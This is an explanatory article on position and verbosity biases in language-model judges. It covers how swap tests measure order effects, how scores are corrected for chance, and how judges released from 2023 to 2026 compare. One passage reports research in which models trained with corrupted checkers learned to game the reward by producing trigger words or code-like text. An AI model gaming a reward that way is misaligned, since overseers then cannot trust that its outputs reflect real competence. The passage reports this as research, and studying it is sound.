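# Whether position and verbosity biases in model judges shrink as judges grow stronger

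## How a language model judges two answers

Developers of language models often need to know which of two answers to a question is better. People can decide, but they are slow and must be paid, so since 2023 other language models have done much of this work. A language model used this way is called a judge. It takes in a question and one or more answers and returns a verdict on their quality. The practice spread after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of human experts. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85% of pairs, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%.

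Those figures leave room for error, and some errors follow a pattern. A verdict can depend on which answer comes first in the prompt and on how long each answer is. Whether these effects shrink as judges grow stronger depends on what causes them and on what "stronger" means.

### One comparison, step by step

Suppose a user has asked two chatbots why the sky is blue, and a developer wants to know which reply is better. The developer puts everything the judge needs into a single prompt. In the default prompt of Zheng and colleagues, an instruction comes first. It casts the model as an impartial judge and names six things to weigh: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The user's question follows, then one reply under the label "Assistant A", then the other under the label "Assistant B". The judge generates a short explanation comparing the two replies and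 ends with a letter: A, B, or C for a tie. A script reads off the letter. This is a pairwise comparison. (A judge can also grade a single answer, say from 1 to 10, in which case there is no second answer and no order to worry about.)

The judge is also instructed not to let the order of the answers, their length or the names of the assistants influence its verdict. Three years later, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave judges from 2024 and 2026 much the same prompt, with six criteria, the same prohibitions and a request for a short explanation before the verdict. Any bias found with such a prompt therefore occurs despite an explicit instruction to avoid it.

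The judge writes its explanation before the letter because a language model generates text from left to right, so what it has written about the two answers can affect its choice. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested judges that gave only the verdict, and many became less consistent on both clear-cut and hard pairs. The paper also checked whether a judge's pairwise verdicts matched the scores it gave to the same answers one at a time. On hard pairs, weaker models often did much worse on this check without the explanation, while a few of the best models held steady or improved slightly.

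A judge's explanation doesn't prove that its verdict is sound, though. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan and chose the one shown first, calling it more detailed. When the researchers swapped the order, GPT-4 called the other answer more detailed and chose that, and each explanation is plausible by itself.

### Two biases and the harm they do

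Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. For example, a judge comparing two equally good recipes for lentil soup might pick whichever comes first. Someone who ran the comparison only once would not notice the bias.

Verbosity bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer for its length beyond what its quality warrants. Suppose a user asks for the boiling point of water at sea level, and one reply gives 100 °C while another gives the same figure and restates it twice. A judge that picks the second reply because it is longer shows verbosity bias. A longer answer to a harder question may well be better because it covers more relevant material, so a higher win rate for longer answers does not by itself establish a bias. A judge can also make the opposite error, a length penalty, by marking an answer down for its length beyond what its quality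 warrants.

How much this matters depends on how people use the verdicts. On a leaderboard, a judge compares each model's answers with an opponent's, and the model's share of wins determines its rank. According to *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), judges also supply rewards during training and select the best of several candidate answers when a model is in use. Developers turn verdicts into training data by pairing each preferred answer with the one it beat.

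In all of these, a systematic error does more damage than a random one of the same size. Suppose two models are equally good, so each deserves to win half of their comparisons. If a judge reverses 10% of its verdicts at random, each model's expected score is still 0.50, and more comparisons bring the measured score closer to it. Suppose instead that the judge picks the longer answer in 10% of pairs regardless of merit, and that one model always writes the longer answer. That model's expected score is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and more comparisons will not bring it back to 0.50.

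In training the difference can be much larger, because the model adapts to the error. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on decimal sums and deliberately corrupted the program that checked the answers. Random errors, which may depend on whether an answer is correct but on nothing else about it, mostly delayed learning. Systematic errors depend on some other feature of the answer, and a model can learn to produce that feature. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", performance levelled off below what clean training achieved. When it accepted any answer containing "python", the models learned to write code-like text with an arbitrary number at the end. *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reports that their accuracy fell to 0.6%, against 85.6% in clean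 training.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of errors matters more than their rate, though they add that random errors also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed. Neither work measured what happens when a judge with a mild bias toward length supplies the reward, and a planted keyword is a cruder target than length. Still, the distinction between structured and random errors also applies to verbosity and position bias. A model in training can learn to write longer answers, but it cannot choose where its answer appears in the judge's prompt. Assigning positions at random turns position bias into something close to noise, though it leaves verbosity bias in place.

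### What makes a judge stronger

Measuring a judge's accuracy requires pairs of answers for which the better one is already known. Three collections of such pairs come up often, and they differ in what "better" means.

MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, has 80 two-turn questions on subjects from writing to mathematics. Its labels are about 3,000 votes by 58 expert labellers, most of them graduate students, on which answer they preferred. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and its labels record which answer is correct and which is subtly wrong. Tan and colleagues took both answers in a pair from the same model so that style would reveal little about which was correct. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) pairs a chosen and a rejected answer to each prompt, and its labels mix correctness and preference. Some pairs set working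 code against buggy code, while many of the chat pairs are closer to a matter of preference.

Tan and colleagues point out that human evaluators facing a hard problem may favour an answer simply because it is longer. When they do, sharing that bias raises a judge's measured accuracy on preference labels and lowers it on correctness labels.

A "stronger" judge can be one that has more parameters (size), came out later (generation), produces more reasoning before its verdict (thinking time), or matches the labels more often (accuracy). These four often don't increase together.

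*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that larger judges are not always more accurate. Within the Qwen3 family, going from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters raised accuracy from 46% to 68% on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs built to mislead judges about which answer follows the instruction. On PandaLM, a set of broader everyday comparisons, accuracy went from 78% to 77%. Newer judges were not reliably more accurate either. Across four successive releases of the MiniMax M2 series, no release had a statistically significant gain over the previous one on any of the pairwise sets.

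Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including the three OpenAI models compared below. Cohen's κ measures accuracy as agreement with the labels, corrected for chance, so 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Net position bias is how far the share of verdicts for the answer shown first departs from one half when each pair is judged in both orders.

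| Judge | Released | κ on MT-Bench | κ on JudgeBench | Net position bias on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.045 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.083 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 0.376 | 0.372 | 0.013 |

GPT-5.4 is almost two years newer than GPT-4o and far more accurate on JudgeBench, yet it has a larger position bias. GPT-5.4-mini is just as new and agrees less with the MT-Bench experts than GPT-4o does, but it has the smallest position bias of the three. Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of both GPT-5.4 models, so the table describes the newer judges without a feature that may make them stronger.

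Reasoning before the verdict seems to help. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), judges that reasoned first were more accurate than those that did not, and more consistent under tests for several biases. The benefits of reasoning also overlap with those of size. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) tested Qwen3 judges of up to 8 billion parameters with and without reasoning, and found that choosing the better mode for each pair of answers helped less as the models grew, because the larger ones already judged better without reasoning.

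Even when judges are ranked by accuracy, the order can depend on the benchmark. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), the open model Kimi-K3 scores higher than Gemma-4-31B on JudgeBench but lower on Arena-Expert, a set of human preferences. The claim that "stronger judges are less biased" therefore can't be checked until "stronger" is defined.

### From training to two explanations

Most judges are general-purpose language models trained in several stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Instruction tuning then trains it on requests paired with good responses, so that it answers a question instead of continuing the text. Zheng and colleagues report that LLaMA-13B, which had only pretraining, scored 2.6 out of 10 on MT-Bench, while Vicuna-13B, the same model after tuning on user conversations, scored 6.4.

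Preference training comes next and uses judgments of which answer is better. In the version that Lambert and colleagues describe, people choose between two answers to the same prompt, and developers train a copy of the language model to predict those choices. The result is a reward model, which gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single score $r(x,y)$. The scores relate to the choices through the formula

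$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}.$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, and equal scores give one half. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the original model so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and trains the original model directly on the chosen and rejected answers. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks where a program checks the result, such as mathematics and code, which rewards correct answers rather than preferred ones.

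A reward model typically scores each answer alone, as Lukassen and colleagues note when they leave reward models out of their tests, so there is no first answer to favour. If the people who supplied the preferences tended to prefer longer answers, a reward model can learn that bias and pass it on. It is much less obvious how it could pass on a bias towards whichever answer comes first.

This leaves two explanations for a judge's biases. The first is that the judge lacks the capability to tell which answer is better, so it falls back on order or length. Tan and colleagues assume this when scoring their benchmark. They count a verdict that reverses with the order as wrong because the judge is guessing or unable to separate the answers. Some evidence supports this explanation. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, forced judges to commit on pairs where they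 would not have opened with a verdict, and the judges picked whichever answer came first. Lukassen and colleagues studied typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of text, and found that most of the irrelevant cues mainly flipped verdicts the model had been unsure of. If this explanation is right, bias should be concentrated in close or difficult pairs and shrink as accuracy rises, whether the accuracy comes from size, newer training or more thinking time. Among the eight judges Yang and colleagues tested, those with higher accuracy on LLMBar changed fewer verdicts when the answers were swapped (a correlation of −0.96), though the researchers call this an association and not a mechanism.

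On the other account, the judge learned its bias in training. Extra capability would then not remove the bias, and might even help a model learn it more thoroughly. The bias should appear or grow when developers add preference training, show up on easy pairs too, and change direction if developers start to reward something else. Position bias may have a source other than preference training. Zheng and colleagues suspected either the training data or the models' left-to-right architecture, but did not settle which.

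The two accounts are compatible, which makes them harder to test. Lack of capability explains why a judge's verdicts are unreliable but not why they lean one way, since a judge that can't tell which answer is better could pick at random. The lean must have another source, and if that source is training, the lean may not show until the judge compares two answers it can barely tell apart.

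## Measuring order effects by swapping the answers

A judge may pick the first answer because it comes first or because it is the better answer. To distinguish these, researchers use a position swap, in which the same judge compares the two answers again in the opposite order.

### Two prompts for each pair

The first prompt shows one reply about the blue sky, X, under the label "Assistant A" and the other, Y, under "Assistant B". The second prompt swaps the two replies and changes nothing else. A script then translates each letter the judge gives back into the reply it stood for. A judge that prefers X on its merits must answer A the first time and B the second, so a judge that gives the same letter twice has reversed its preference.

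| Verdict in the first order | Verdict after the swap | Preferred reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | X, then X | consistent |
| B | A | Y, then Y | consistent |
| A | A | X, then Y | first slot both times |
| B | B | Y, then X | second slot both times |

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, call a preference for the first slot primacy and a preference for the second slot recency. If the prompt allows ties, a judge can also change its verdict from a win to a tie, and researchers have to decide whether to count that as a change. With three or more answers, Shi and colleagues use as many orders as there are answers, so that each answer appears once in every position.

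If a judge sees each pair in only one order, the layout of the test data can make position bias look like accuracy. Lukassen and colleagues took their pairs from CALM, a benchmark of judge biases, and found that the released data always put the better answer first. A judge that always chose the first answer would score 100% on such data, so they shuffled the order before testing. Norman and colleagues found the same layout in RewardBench and randomized the positions.

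Undecided verdicts can also look like position bias. Three of the typed decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested always return the first option when they give both answers a probability of one half, so the researchers left those verdicts out.

### How often verdicts flip, and which way

Suppose a judge compares $n$ pairs in both orders, with no ties. Let $n_1$ be the number of pairs on which it picks the first slot both times, and $n_2$ the number on which it picks the second slot both times. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the preferred answer changes:

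$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{n_1 + n_2}{n}.$$

For net position bias, what counts is the first slot's share of all $2n$ verdicts. A consistent pair gives one verdict to each slot, so only the flipped pairs can move that share away from one half:

$$\text{net position bias} = \left|\frac{2n_1 + (n - n_1 - n_2)}{2n} - \frac{1}{2}\right| = \frac{|n_1 - n_2|}{2n}.$$

A judge that sees 100 pairs in both orders gives 200 verdicts. If it picks the first slot both times for 20 pairs and the same answer both times for the other 80, the first slot wins 40 + 80 = 120 verdicts, or 60%. The flip rate is 20% and the net position bias is 0.10. If the judge instead always picks the first slot for 10 pairs and the second slot for another 10, each slot wins 100 verdicts. The flip rate is still 20%, but the net position bias is 0.

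The flip rate matters to someone who relies on individual verdicts, since in both cases the order decides one pair in five. For someone who ranks models and always shows the same model first, the net bias matters, because only a lean towards one slot gives that model a systematic advantage. However, a judge that favours the first answer in coding and the second in writing may have a net bias near zero once the tasks are pooled, because the two leans cancel. Shi and colleagues found that the direction of preference varied a good deal between tasks, even for the same judge.

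Shi and colleagues define three measures. One of them, position consistency, is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the same answer in every order. With two answers and no ties, it equals one minus the flip rate.

Preference fairness gives the direction. It runs from −1, when every pair goes to the first slot, to 1, when every pair goes to the second. Its raw score weights each count of flipped pairs by that count's share of all flipped pairs:

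$$\text{PF}_{\text{raw}} = n_2 \cdot \frac{n_2}{n_1 + n_2} - n_1 \cdot \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2} = n_2 - n_1.$$

The weights in the formula cancel, leaving a difference between two counts. Rescaling this difference to the range from −1 to 1 then means dividing it by $n$. For pairs without ties, preference fairness is therefore twice the net position bias, with a sign that shows the direction.

| Judge (100 pairs) | First slot both times | Second slot both times | Flip rate | Position consistency | Net position bias | Preference fairness |
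|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 20 | 0 | 20% | 80% | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| Mixed | 15 | 5 | 20% | 80% | 0.05 | −0.10 |
| Balanced | 10 | 10 | 20% | 80% | 0 | 0 |

Shi and colleagues designed their preference fairness score so that it would not penalize consistent judges. Some earlier studies measured only what share of the flipped pairs went to the first slot. By that measure, a judge that flips on 2 pairs out of 100 is as one-sided as a judge that flips on 50, if every flip is towards the first slot. The preference fairness scores of these two judges are −0.02 and −0.50.

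The third measure, repetition stability, doesn't involve a swap. The judge receives the same prompt several times, and the researchers record how often it gives its most frequent verdict. If it answers A, A and B, its stability on that prompt is 2/3. The score is the average over all $N$ prompts,

$$\text{RS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{\max_k c_{jk}}{m_j},$$

where $m_j$ is the number of times the judge received prompt $j$ and $c_{jk}$ is how often it chose option $k$. The scale is easy to misread. Shi and colleagues sent each prompt three times, and on MT-Bench they allowed only two verdicts. A judge that tossed a coin would then give the same verdict three times in a quarter of cases and split two to one in the rest, for an average of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.75. A stability of 0.75 in that test means no stability at all.

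Giving a judge two identical answers tests for position bias without a swap. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges* (a later paper with the same title as Shi and colleagues'), gave five judges 50 such pairs. The bias score was the share of verdicts for the first answer minus the share for the second, and it was at most 0.04 for every judge. But a judge can detect that the answers are identical and call a tie, which is much easier than weighing two different answers. Soumik found that some of the same judges reversed their verdicts on pairs of different answers when the order was swapped, and distinguishes this "position sensitivity" from the lean toward one position that identical answers measure.

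### Subtracting chance

A judge may change its verdict after a swap even if order has no effect on it, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Norman and colleagues cite tests in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70% at temperature 1. A judge that repeats only 70% of its verdicts would have a flip rate of about 30% even with no position bias. Lowering the temperature isn't always possible, since three of the five general-purpose judges from 2026 that Lukassen and colleagues tested don't accept a temperature setting.

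Lukassen and colleagues therefore sent each original prompt twice and the swapped prompt once. The consistency rate, CR, is the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the identical prompt was sent again. The robustness rate, RR, is the share that stayed the same after the swap. The excess is the share of verdicts that the swap changed, minus the share that repetition changed:

$$E = (1 - \text{RR}) - (1 - \text{CR}) = \text{CR} - \text{RR}.$$

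Claude Haiku 5.5 had an RR of 0.85 and a CR of 0.91, meaning that swapping the answers changed 15% of its verdicts and sending the same prompt again changed 9%. The order effect beyond chance was therefore 6 percentage points. The flip rate alone would make it look more than twice as large.

The correction can also reveal differences between judges whose verdicts change at similar rates after a swap. Lukassen and colleagues tested both Clef, a typed decision model built on Qwen3.8-27B, and Qwen itself as judges. Swapping the answers changed 13.9% of Clef's verdicts and 14.8% of Qwen's, a difference well within chance. But Clef repeated essentially all of its verdicts on identical prompts, while Qwen repeated 91%, so the excess is 14 in 100 for Clef and 6 in 100 for Qwen.

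The excess is a cautious measure, because chance can undo what the swap did. Suppose the swap by itself would change a share $q$ of verdicts, and chance would change a share $r = 1 - \text{CR}$. With two possible verdicts, a verdict that changes twice ends where it began, so it differs from the original only if exactly one of the two causes acts. If the causes are independent,

$$1 - \text{RR} = q(1-r) + (1-q)r,$$

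and subtracting $r$ gives

$$E = q(1 - 2r) = q(2\,\text{CR} - 1).$$

In the researchers' example, the swap alone would change 20 verdicts in 100, and chance alone would change 10. When both act together, chance reverses 2 of the 20 changes caused by the swap and changes 8 of the other 80 verdicts, so 18 + 8 = 26 verdicts change. Subtracting the 10 expected from chance gives an excess of 16 verdicts in 100, or 0.16, which is less than the true effect of 0.20.

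The argument holds even if chance and order don't act independently. If both change the verdict on a share $s$ of pairs, the excess is $q - 2s$, which can't exceed $q$. Apart from sampling error, the excess therefore never overstates the effect of order, as long as chance changes verdicts equally often on swapped and repeated prompts. For Claude Haiku 5.5, dividing 0.06 by 2 × 0.91 − 1 would give about 0.07. Lukassen and colleagues chose not to apply this correction because chance and order probably act on many of the same pairs, and the division would magnify the noise in the results for the least consistent judges.

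They used a permutation test to check whether an excess could have arisen by chance. If order has no effect, the verdict on the swapped prompt is just another verdict on the same pair, so exchanging it with the repeated verdict should make no systematic difference. They exchanged the two at random 10,000 times and counted how often the resulting excess was at least as large as the real one. To count only effects big enough to matter, they called an effect a bias only if its whole 95% interval lay above 5 in 100. The interval for Claude Haiku 5.5 runs from 2 to 9, so its order effect is statistically detectable, but they class it as unclear because the interval extends below 5.

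A repeatable judge isn't necessarily fair, because repetition measures the noise in a verdict, and a bias that acts the same way every time adds no noise. A judge that always picked the first answer would repeat itself perfectly. Norman and colleagues found two judges that combined high repeatability with position bias. Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 means perfect agreement with itself, and a net position bias of 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.988 and 0.125. Among the typed decision models, Kev 4B and Tev1 4B repeated every verdict on identical prompts, yet their excess after a swap was 19 and 24 in 100.

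Flips that remain after correcting for chance also need not favor one position. Perplexity Decider, another typed model, also gave the same verdict whenever a comparison was repeated in the same order, and swapping the answers changed 8% of its verdicts. But the share of verdicts for the second slot stayed the same. Order reliably affected its verdicts on particular pairs, but the effects cancelled out overall, much as they did for the balanced judge in the table above.

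### What a second order can repair

Swapping is also the most common remedy. A developer runs every comparison in both orders and combines the verdicts, which doubles the cost of judging. If the judge returns probabilities, the simplest method is to average them. Suppose a judge gives reply X a probability of 0.80 when X comes first and 0.40 when it comes second. The average is 0.60, so X wins. The result no longer depends on order, because each reply appears once in each position.

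Removing the bias doesn't necessarily make the judge much more accurate. When Lukassen and colleagues averaged over both orders for eight typed decision models on 439 pairs, accuracy changed by −0.2 to +3.8 points. Only the largest gain, for Tev1 4B, had a 95% interval that excluded zero.

Averaging can change the verdict only on flipped pairs, because on a consistent pair both probabilities favour the same answer. Exactly one of the two verdicts on a flipped pair is right, so a single verdict in a random order would be right half the time. If averaging picked the right answer on every flipped pair, accuracy would therefore rise by half the flip rate. Tev1 4B flipped on 25% of pairs, so it could have gained about 12 points, but it gained 3.8. Kev 4B flipped on 19% and gained nothing. Averaging helps only if the judge is more confident in the order in which it is right.

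Most judges return a letter and no probability. The usual rule for these judges is to keep a verdict if both orders agree and to count a disagreement as a tie. Suppose the one-sided judge from the table, which gives 20 pairs in 100 to whichever answer comes first, compares two equally good models and splits the other 80 pairs evenly. If one model's answers always come first, that model wins 40 + 20 = 60 comparisons. If the judge sees both orders and each of the 20 disagreements counts as a tie worth half a point, the model scores 40 + 10 = 50, the correct score for two equally good models.

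Shi and colleagues calculate win rates in this way. For a model with $C_w$ consistent wins, $C_t$ consistent ties and $C_I$ disagreements in $n$ pairs, the overall win rate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[C_w + \tfrac{1}{2}(C_t + C_I)\right].$$

Discarding the disagreements instead can exaggerate the difference between two models. A model with 60 consistent wins, 20 consistent losses and 20 disagreements scores 70% by the formula and 75% if only the consistent pairs count. Shi and colleagues keep the disagreements because they often involve answers of similar quality, and discarding them hides how close the models are.

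A tie still doesn't decide which answer is better. If one answer contains a subtle error that the judge can't detect, judging the pair again in the opposite order won't reveal it. The second judgment can only show that the first verdict depended on the order.

### When a tie counts as a mistake

Soumik's study shows that the value of swapping depends on how disagreements are scored. It compared nine ways of reducing bias, including one that only swapped the answers and counted any disagreement between the two orders as a tie. With this method, accuracy on 200 of LLMBar's misleading pairs fell for all five judges, and the drop was statistically significant for three of them after correction for the number of tests.

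| Judge | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, both orders | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 76.0% | 66.0% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 62.3% | 65.0% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.5% | 60.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | 70.0% | 58.0% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 78.5% | 63.5% | 68.2% |

The three significant drops, at the top of the table, are 7.5, 11.1 and 6.5 points. Soumik concludes that developers should avoid swapping on this kind of data because the ties discard correct verdicts.

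The scoring rule makes it almost inevitable that combining the verdicts from both orders lowers accuracy. Soumik counted a verdict as correct only if it matched the label exactly, so a tie was wrong whenever one answer was labeled the winner. Every pair in LLMBar has a winner, so the combined verdict was correct there only if the judge was right in both orders. Apart from small variations between runs, the combined verdict could not have scored higher than either order alone.

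The loss would disappear if a tie earned half a point and GPT-4o's reversals ran equally in both directions. About 11% of pairs would then have gone from right to wrong after the swap, and another 11% from wrong to right. Half a point for each of these pairs would add about 11 points to the score of 62.3% and return it to its original level. On that assumption, the swap replaced verdicts that were right half the time with ties, without making GPT-4o's judgment better or worse.

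The human labels on MT-Bench include ties, so a tie can be the right verdict. Swapping the answers raised agreement with these labels for all five judges, but most of the gains were small. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain of 4.7 points was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

Whether to count a disagreement as a tie should therefore depend on how the verdicts will be used. When ranking models, giving each answer half a point does little harm. If the judge has to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer and gets no credit for abstaining, a single verdict will score better, even when it is partly a guess. If someone can review the pairs again, disagreements show which ones need it. Lukassen and colleagues similarly suggest that developers using typed decision models can pass the least confident verdicts to a second judge.

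The judge has to compare the answers better to resolve those pairs. When Soumik combined a swap with the plain prompt on MT-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4 tied 32.8% of pairs. With the same swap, a prompt that also asked for step-by-step analysis and scores on five criteria reduced ties to 12.5% and raised agreement with the human labels from 58.8% to 69.5%. On LLMBar, step-by-step analysis without a swap raised the same judge's accuracy from 74% to 87%.

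## Order effects in released judges from 2023 to 2026

### The judges of 2023 and 2024

In the first swap tests, the order of the answers decided a large share of the verdicts. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions of MT-Bench twice to get pairs of similar answers, and three judges compared every pair in both orders.

| Judge | Same answer both times | First slot both times | Second slot both times | No valid verdict |
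|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |

All three judges tended to prefer the answer shown first. GPT-4 was the most consistent, but it still reversed its preference on 35% of pairs when the answers swapped places. Claude-v1 seems to have reacted partly to the label "Assistant A", because its consistency rose to 56.2% when the researchers renamed the assistants.

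Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, showed that answer order could reverse a ranking. They compared Vicuna-13B, a small open chatbot, with ChatGPT on 80 questions, using ChatGPT and GPT-4 as judges. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answers came first and 82.5% (66 of 80) when they came second. Swapping the order changed GPT-4's verdict on 37 of the same 80 pairs, but on only 4 of 80 when Vicuna faced Alpaca-13B, a clearly weaker model.

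ChatGPT favoured the second slot in the test by Wang and colleagues, although GPT-3.5, the model behind it, favoured the first slot in the test by Zheng and colleagues. One difference was that Zheng and colleagues' prompt asked for an explanation and a letter, while Wang and colleagues' prompt asked for a score for each answer. The direction of a judge's position bias may therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model.

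Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the CALM benchmark in *Justice or Prejudice?* and found that order effects grew with the number of answers being compared. With three or four answers, most of the six judges they tested kept fewer than half of their verdicts when the order changed. Some of that drop could occur even if order had no stronger effect on longer lists, because a judge that picks at random repeats its choice half the time with two answers, a third of the time with three and a quarter of the time with four.

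### Old and new judges on the same pairs

These early results don't form a trend, because each group of researchers used its own questions and prompt. Lukassen and colleagues removed that difference by sending identical prompts to older and newer judges. Their position test uses 439 questions, on topics from code to role play, taken from five public datasets for direct preference optimisation. CALM's released data has only two answers per question, one preferred and one rejected, so the test couldn't cover longer lists of answers.

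CALM tested two of the judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, in 2024, and both are still available. The other five are from 2026. Each judge wrote a short explanation and then chose A or B; it could not declare a tie. The table gives the order effect beyond chance (the excess) per 100 verdicts. The last column shows how much an answer's share of wins changed when it moved from first to second place, with the figure for the better answer listed before the figure for the worse one.

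| Judge | Verdicts kept on repetition | Verdicts kept after the swap | Excess per 100 (95% interval) | Change in win share in second place, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 96% | 59% | 37 (32 to 42) | −42 / −36 |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 74% | 21 (17 to 25) | −22 / −23 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 91% | 85% | 6 (2 to 10) | −6 / −8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 91% | 85% | 6 (2 to 9) | −2 / +1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98% | 95% | 3 (1 to 5) | 0 / −2 |
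| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96% | 93% | 3 (1 to 6) | 0 / +1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97% | 96% | 1 (−1 to 3) | −2 / 0 |

The gap between the two groups is much larger than the uncertainty. The highest upper limit among the 2026 judges is 10, and the lowest lower limit among the older judges is 17. OpenAI is the only developer with models in both groups, and the figures for its judges fell from 37 to 21 to 3.

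The excess is small but statistically detectable for four of the five newer judges, all except Gemini 3.8 Flash. The researchers count a judge as biased when its whole interval lies above 5 in 100. Both older judges meet this rule and none of the newer ones do, but the result is unclear for Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B because their intervals include 5.

Both older judges clearly favoured the first slot. Among the newer ones, only Qwen3.8-27B has a noticeable lean, also towards the first slot. Claude Haiku 5.5 has the same excess as Qwen3.8-27B but almost no lean towards either slot.

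The improvement was specific to order. Averaged over all twelve tests in the study, the median 2026 judge changed 9.7 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, slightly more than GPT-4o's 8.7. Rewriting an answer in an emotional tone changed 30 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for GPT-4o and between 29 and 38 for the newer judges. If the 2026 models had become harder to sway with irrelevant features in general, these numbers should have fallen too.

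The sample has only seven judges, and both older ones come from OpenAI, so the result can't show how judges from Anthropic, Google or Alibaba changed over the same period. The prompt also tells judges to ignore the order. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o were told this too, so the instruction alone can't explain the gap, but newer models may follow it better. If so, the newer judges could show larger order effects without it.

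The questions and answers are public, and newer models may have seen them in training. A judge that remembered which answer the dataset preferred would choose it in either position. The newer judges agreed with the dataset's preference in 72% to 80% of cases, so they did not remember every preferred answer, but they may have remembered some.

The judges' reasoning settings also differed. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash can't run without hidden reasoning, so the researchers set it to low effort for those two and switched it off for the other 2026 judges. Those two have some of the lowest excesses. But Claude Sonnet 5.5, without hidden reasoning, matched GPT-6.1 Sol, and even Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Haiku 5.5 did far better than GPT-4o. A judge therefore doesn't need hidden reasoning to have a small order effect, at least when it writes a visible explanation first.

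Newly released judges can have position bias too. Lukassen and colleagues ran the same test on eight typed decision models, which return probabilities instead of text and were at most a few weeks old at the time. All eight met the criterion for position bias, with an excess between 8 and 24 in 100. Two of the eight, Solar Decide and D1, favoured the first slot, while Tev1 4B and several others favoured the second. The researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was the additional training, the form of the request, the missing explanation or the way the verdict was read off.

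### Twenty-one judges on MT-Bench

Norman and colleagues tested more judges and found a less regular pattern. They ran 21 models from nine providers in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments in 118 runs. In one set of runs they measured agreement with the labels, in another they sent the same pairs several times, and in a third they showed each pair in both orders to measure position and length effects. The third set used only MT-Bench, which has 2,391 expert-labelled comparisons. All judges ran at temperature 0 with the same prompt template.

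Net position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The medians by year of release are as follows.

| Released | Judges | Median net position bias | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4 | 0.052 | 0.045 (GPT-4o) | 0.058 (Mixtral 8x22B) |
| 2025 | 9 | 0.050 | 0.002 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.192 (Qwen 3 8B) |
| 2026 | 8 | 0.018 | 0.004 (Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5) | 0.083 (GPT-5.4) |

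The 2026 group has the lowest median, but the groups overlap heavily. The two most biased judges are from 2025, and GPT-5.4 has a larger bias than any of the four judges from 2024. GPT-4.1 was released between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, and its bias of 0.053 is also between theirs, so someone who looked only at OpenAI's full-size models would conclude that position bias was growing.

Before they ran the newest models, Norman and colleagues predicted that three judges designed to reason at length would all have a bias below 0.05. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 0.038. GPT-5.4 reached 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 0.094. This is a weak test of reasoning, though, because the researchers had suppressed it to keep the judges comparable and the verdicts short. They turned it off in GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 and limited Gemini 3.1 Pro to 128 tokens of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the lowest bias of all, had the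 same limit. Gemini 2.5 Flash had no reasoning allowance and a bias of 0.125, but the Pro and Flash models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

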